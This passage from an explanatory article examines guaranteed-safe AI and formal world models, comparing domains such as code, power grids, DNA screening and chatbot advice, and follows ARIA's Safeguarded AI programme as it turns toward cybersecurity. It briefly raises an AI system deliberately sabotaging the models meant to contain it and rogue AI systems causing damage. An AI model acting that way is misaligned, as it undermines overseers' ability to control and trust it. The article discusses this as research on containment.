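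If all this worked, engineers would have an enormous table of probabilities. A verifier could calculate with it, but an expert couldn't use it to learn why the model rates a junction as safe. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in the table, but Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent uses that information to plan.

Another option is to have AI systems write models for people to read. Ammann suggests assistants that draft parts of a model, propose changes and look for surprising consequences, while human experts review the result. Ammann doesn't want to automate the whole job, since mistakes or deliberate sabotage by the AI system could then end up in the model that is supposed to contain it.

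Dickson doubted that AI would help with modelling before it was too late. AI has progressed very fast since then, and according to Ammann's May 2026 thesis, AI agents now write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Ammann also argues that when machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Faster AI therefore makes large models much easier to write, but that alone doesn't help reviewers find what is missing from them.

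### Where is a good enough model available now?

Much of the dispute disappears once people say which part of the world they want to model. Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI suits electrical grids and supply chains but is an unpromising way to build safe chatbots.

| Domain | Fixed dynamics? | Known states? | Enough data? | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and hardware | Yes for code, nearly for chips | Yes, inside the system | Proofs about code need almost none | Attackers, whom the proof can assume to send any input |
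| Power grids | Mostly, though equipment ages | Mostly | Plenty for normal days, little for rare failures | Millions of customers, who average out unless they act together |
| Checking DNA orders against an approved list | Yes | Yes | The check needs none, but the experts who write the list need a lot | Customers, whom the check can assume to be malicious |
| Predicting whether new DNA is harmful | Yes, but scientists understand them poorly | No | Far too little | Anyone who might misuse the product |
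| Open-ended advice | No | No | Plenty of text, little about what readers did next | Nearly everything depends on them |

Code is the clearest success because a programming language has exact rules, so a model of a program can be exactly right. Ammann recounts a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by experts on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A proof about the code still doesn't cover a faulty transistor unless the model includes the hardware.

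It is much harder to prove that a program won't damage anything else. Even if an AI agent's program is flawless, it might send an ordinary request to an old server and trigger a bug that nobody knew about. To rule this out, the verifier would need a model of every server the program might contact. Formal verification is therefore better at protecting a system from an AI agent than at certifying that the agent is harmless to the whole internet.

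Power grids are harder to model than code, but engineers know the physics and take many measurements. Customers are also easier to predict in bulk than individually. Suppose each of a million households has a 1% chance of boiling a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. If they decide independently, demand will be close to 20 megawatts, with a typical deviation of about 0.2 megawatts. If a tenth of them boil their kettles at once during half-time in a football match, demand jumps to 200 megawatts. An AI controller could cause a similar jump by announcing cheap electricity for the next five minutes, so the model has to cover how customers respond to the controller.

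For DNA screening, the answer depends on what the proof is meant to show. Hatfield-Dodds describes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro as requiring synthesis machines to verify that a sequence is safe for humans, which he estimates would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant something simpler. For example, a biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else.

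Such a machine needs no model of the human body. The board answers the biological question instead, and it can take its time over each sequence and consult whatever evidence exists. Moving the problem is a real improvement here, but it slows research. There are about $10^{60}$ possible sequences of only 100 DNA letters, so almost all of them are off the list, and a researcher with a new idea has to wait for approval.

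Open-ended advice is at the other extreme, since almost any fact about the reader or the world can affect whether the advice does harm. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation. A chatbot's reply may end up in a private e-mail or a political speech, so its developers don't know whose mind they would have to model. A true statement can also mislead when somebody quotes it out of context.

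Ammann hopes that many narrow applications will together provide broad coverage, and that secure infrastructure will limit the damage a rogue AI system or a criminal could do elsewhere. This goal is sensible but narrower than a guarantee for a general AI system. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicitly written software at some tasks, and the risks of using it for those tasks would still need another solution.

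### Why ARIA changed course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards the top of this table. It began in 2024 with plans for guaranteed control of physical systems and for a team to develop specialised AI for the modelling and proofs.

In November 2025 the agency dropped the competition for that team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He argues that general-purpose AI would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. The agency decided instead to build a broader set of tools that any AI system could use, and said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

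Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for links that once ran over dedicated wires, and AI is making sophisticated attacks possible for more people. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and software gives much faster feedback than physical systems.

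In 2026 the programme shifted its applications towards cybersecurity and cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems. Ammann's programme page again cites the speed of AI progress as a reason. The physical applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which the programme now considers false. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

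Ammann's May 2026 thesis cites the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient. The urgency was clear in October 2026, when governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

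Neither reason implies that world models failed, and the programme hasn't given up on physical systems. Existing projects will run to their planned end. One of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the chains work. The thesis also lists energy, transport and medical devices among the areas the programme wants to reach as the tools mature. But because the programme is starting with cybersecurity, its early results will mostly come from the domain where accurate models are easiest to write. A verified firewall would be valuable and would show how far AI can speed up proofs, but Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds could welcome it and still doubt that a model of a street can be accurate enough.
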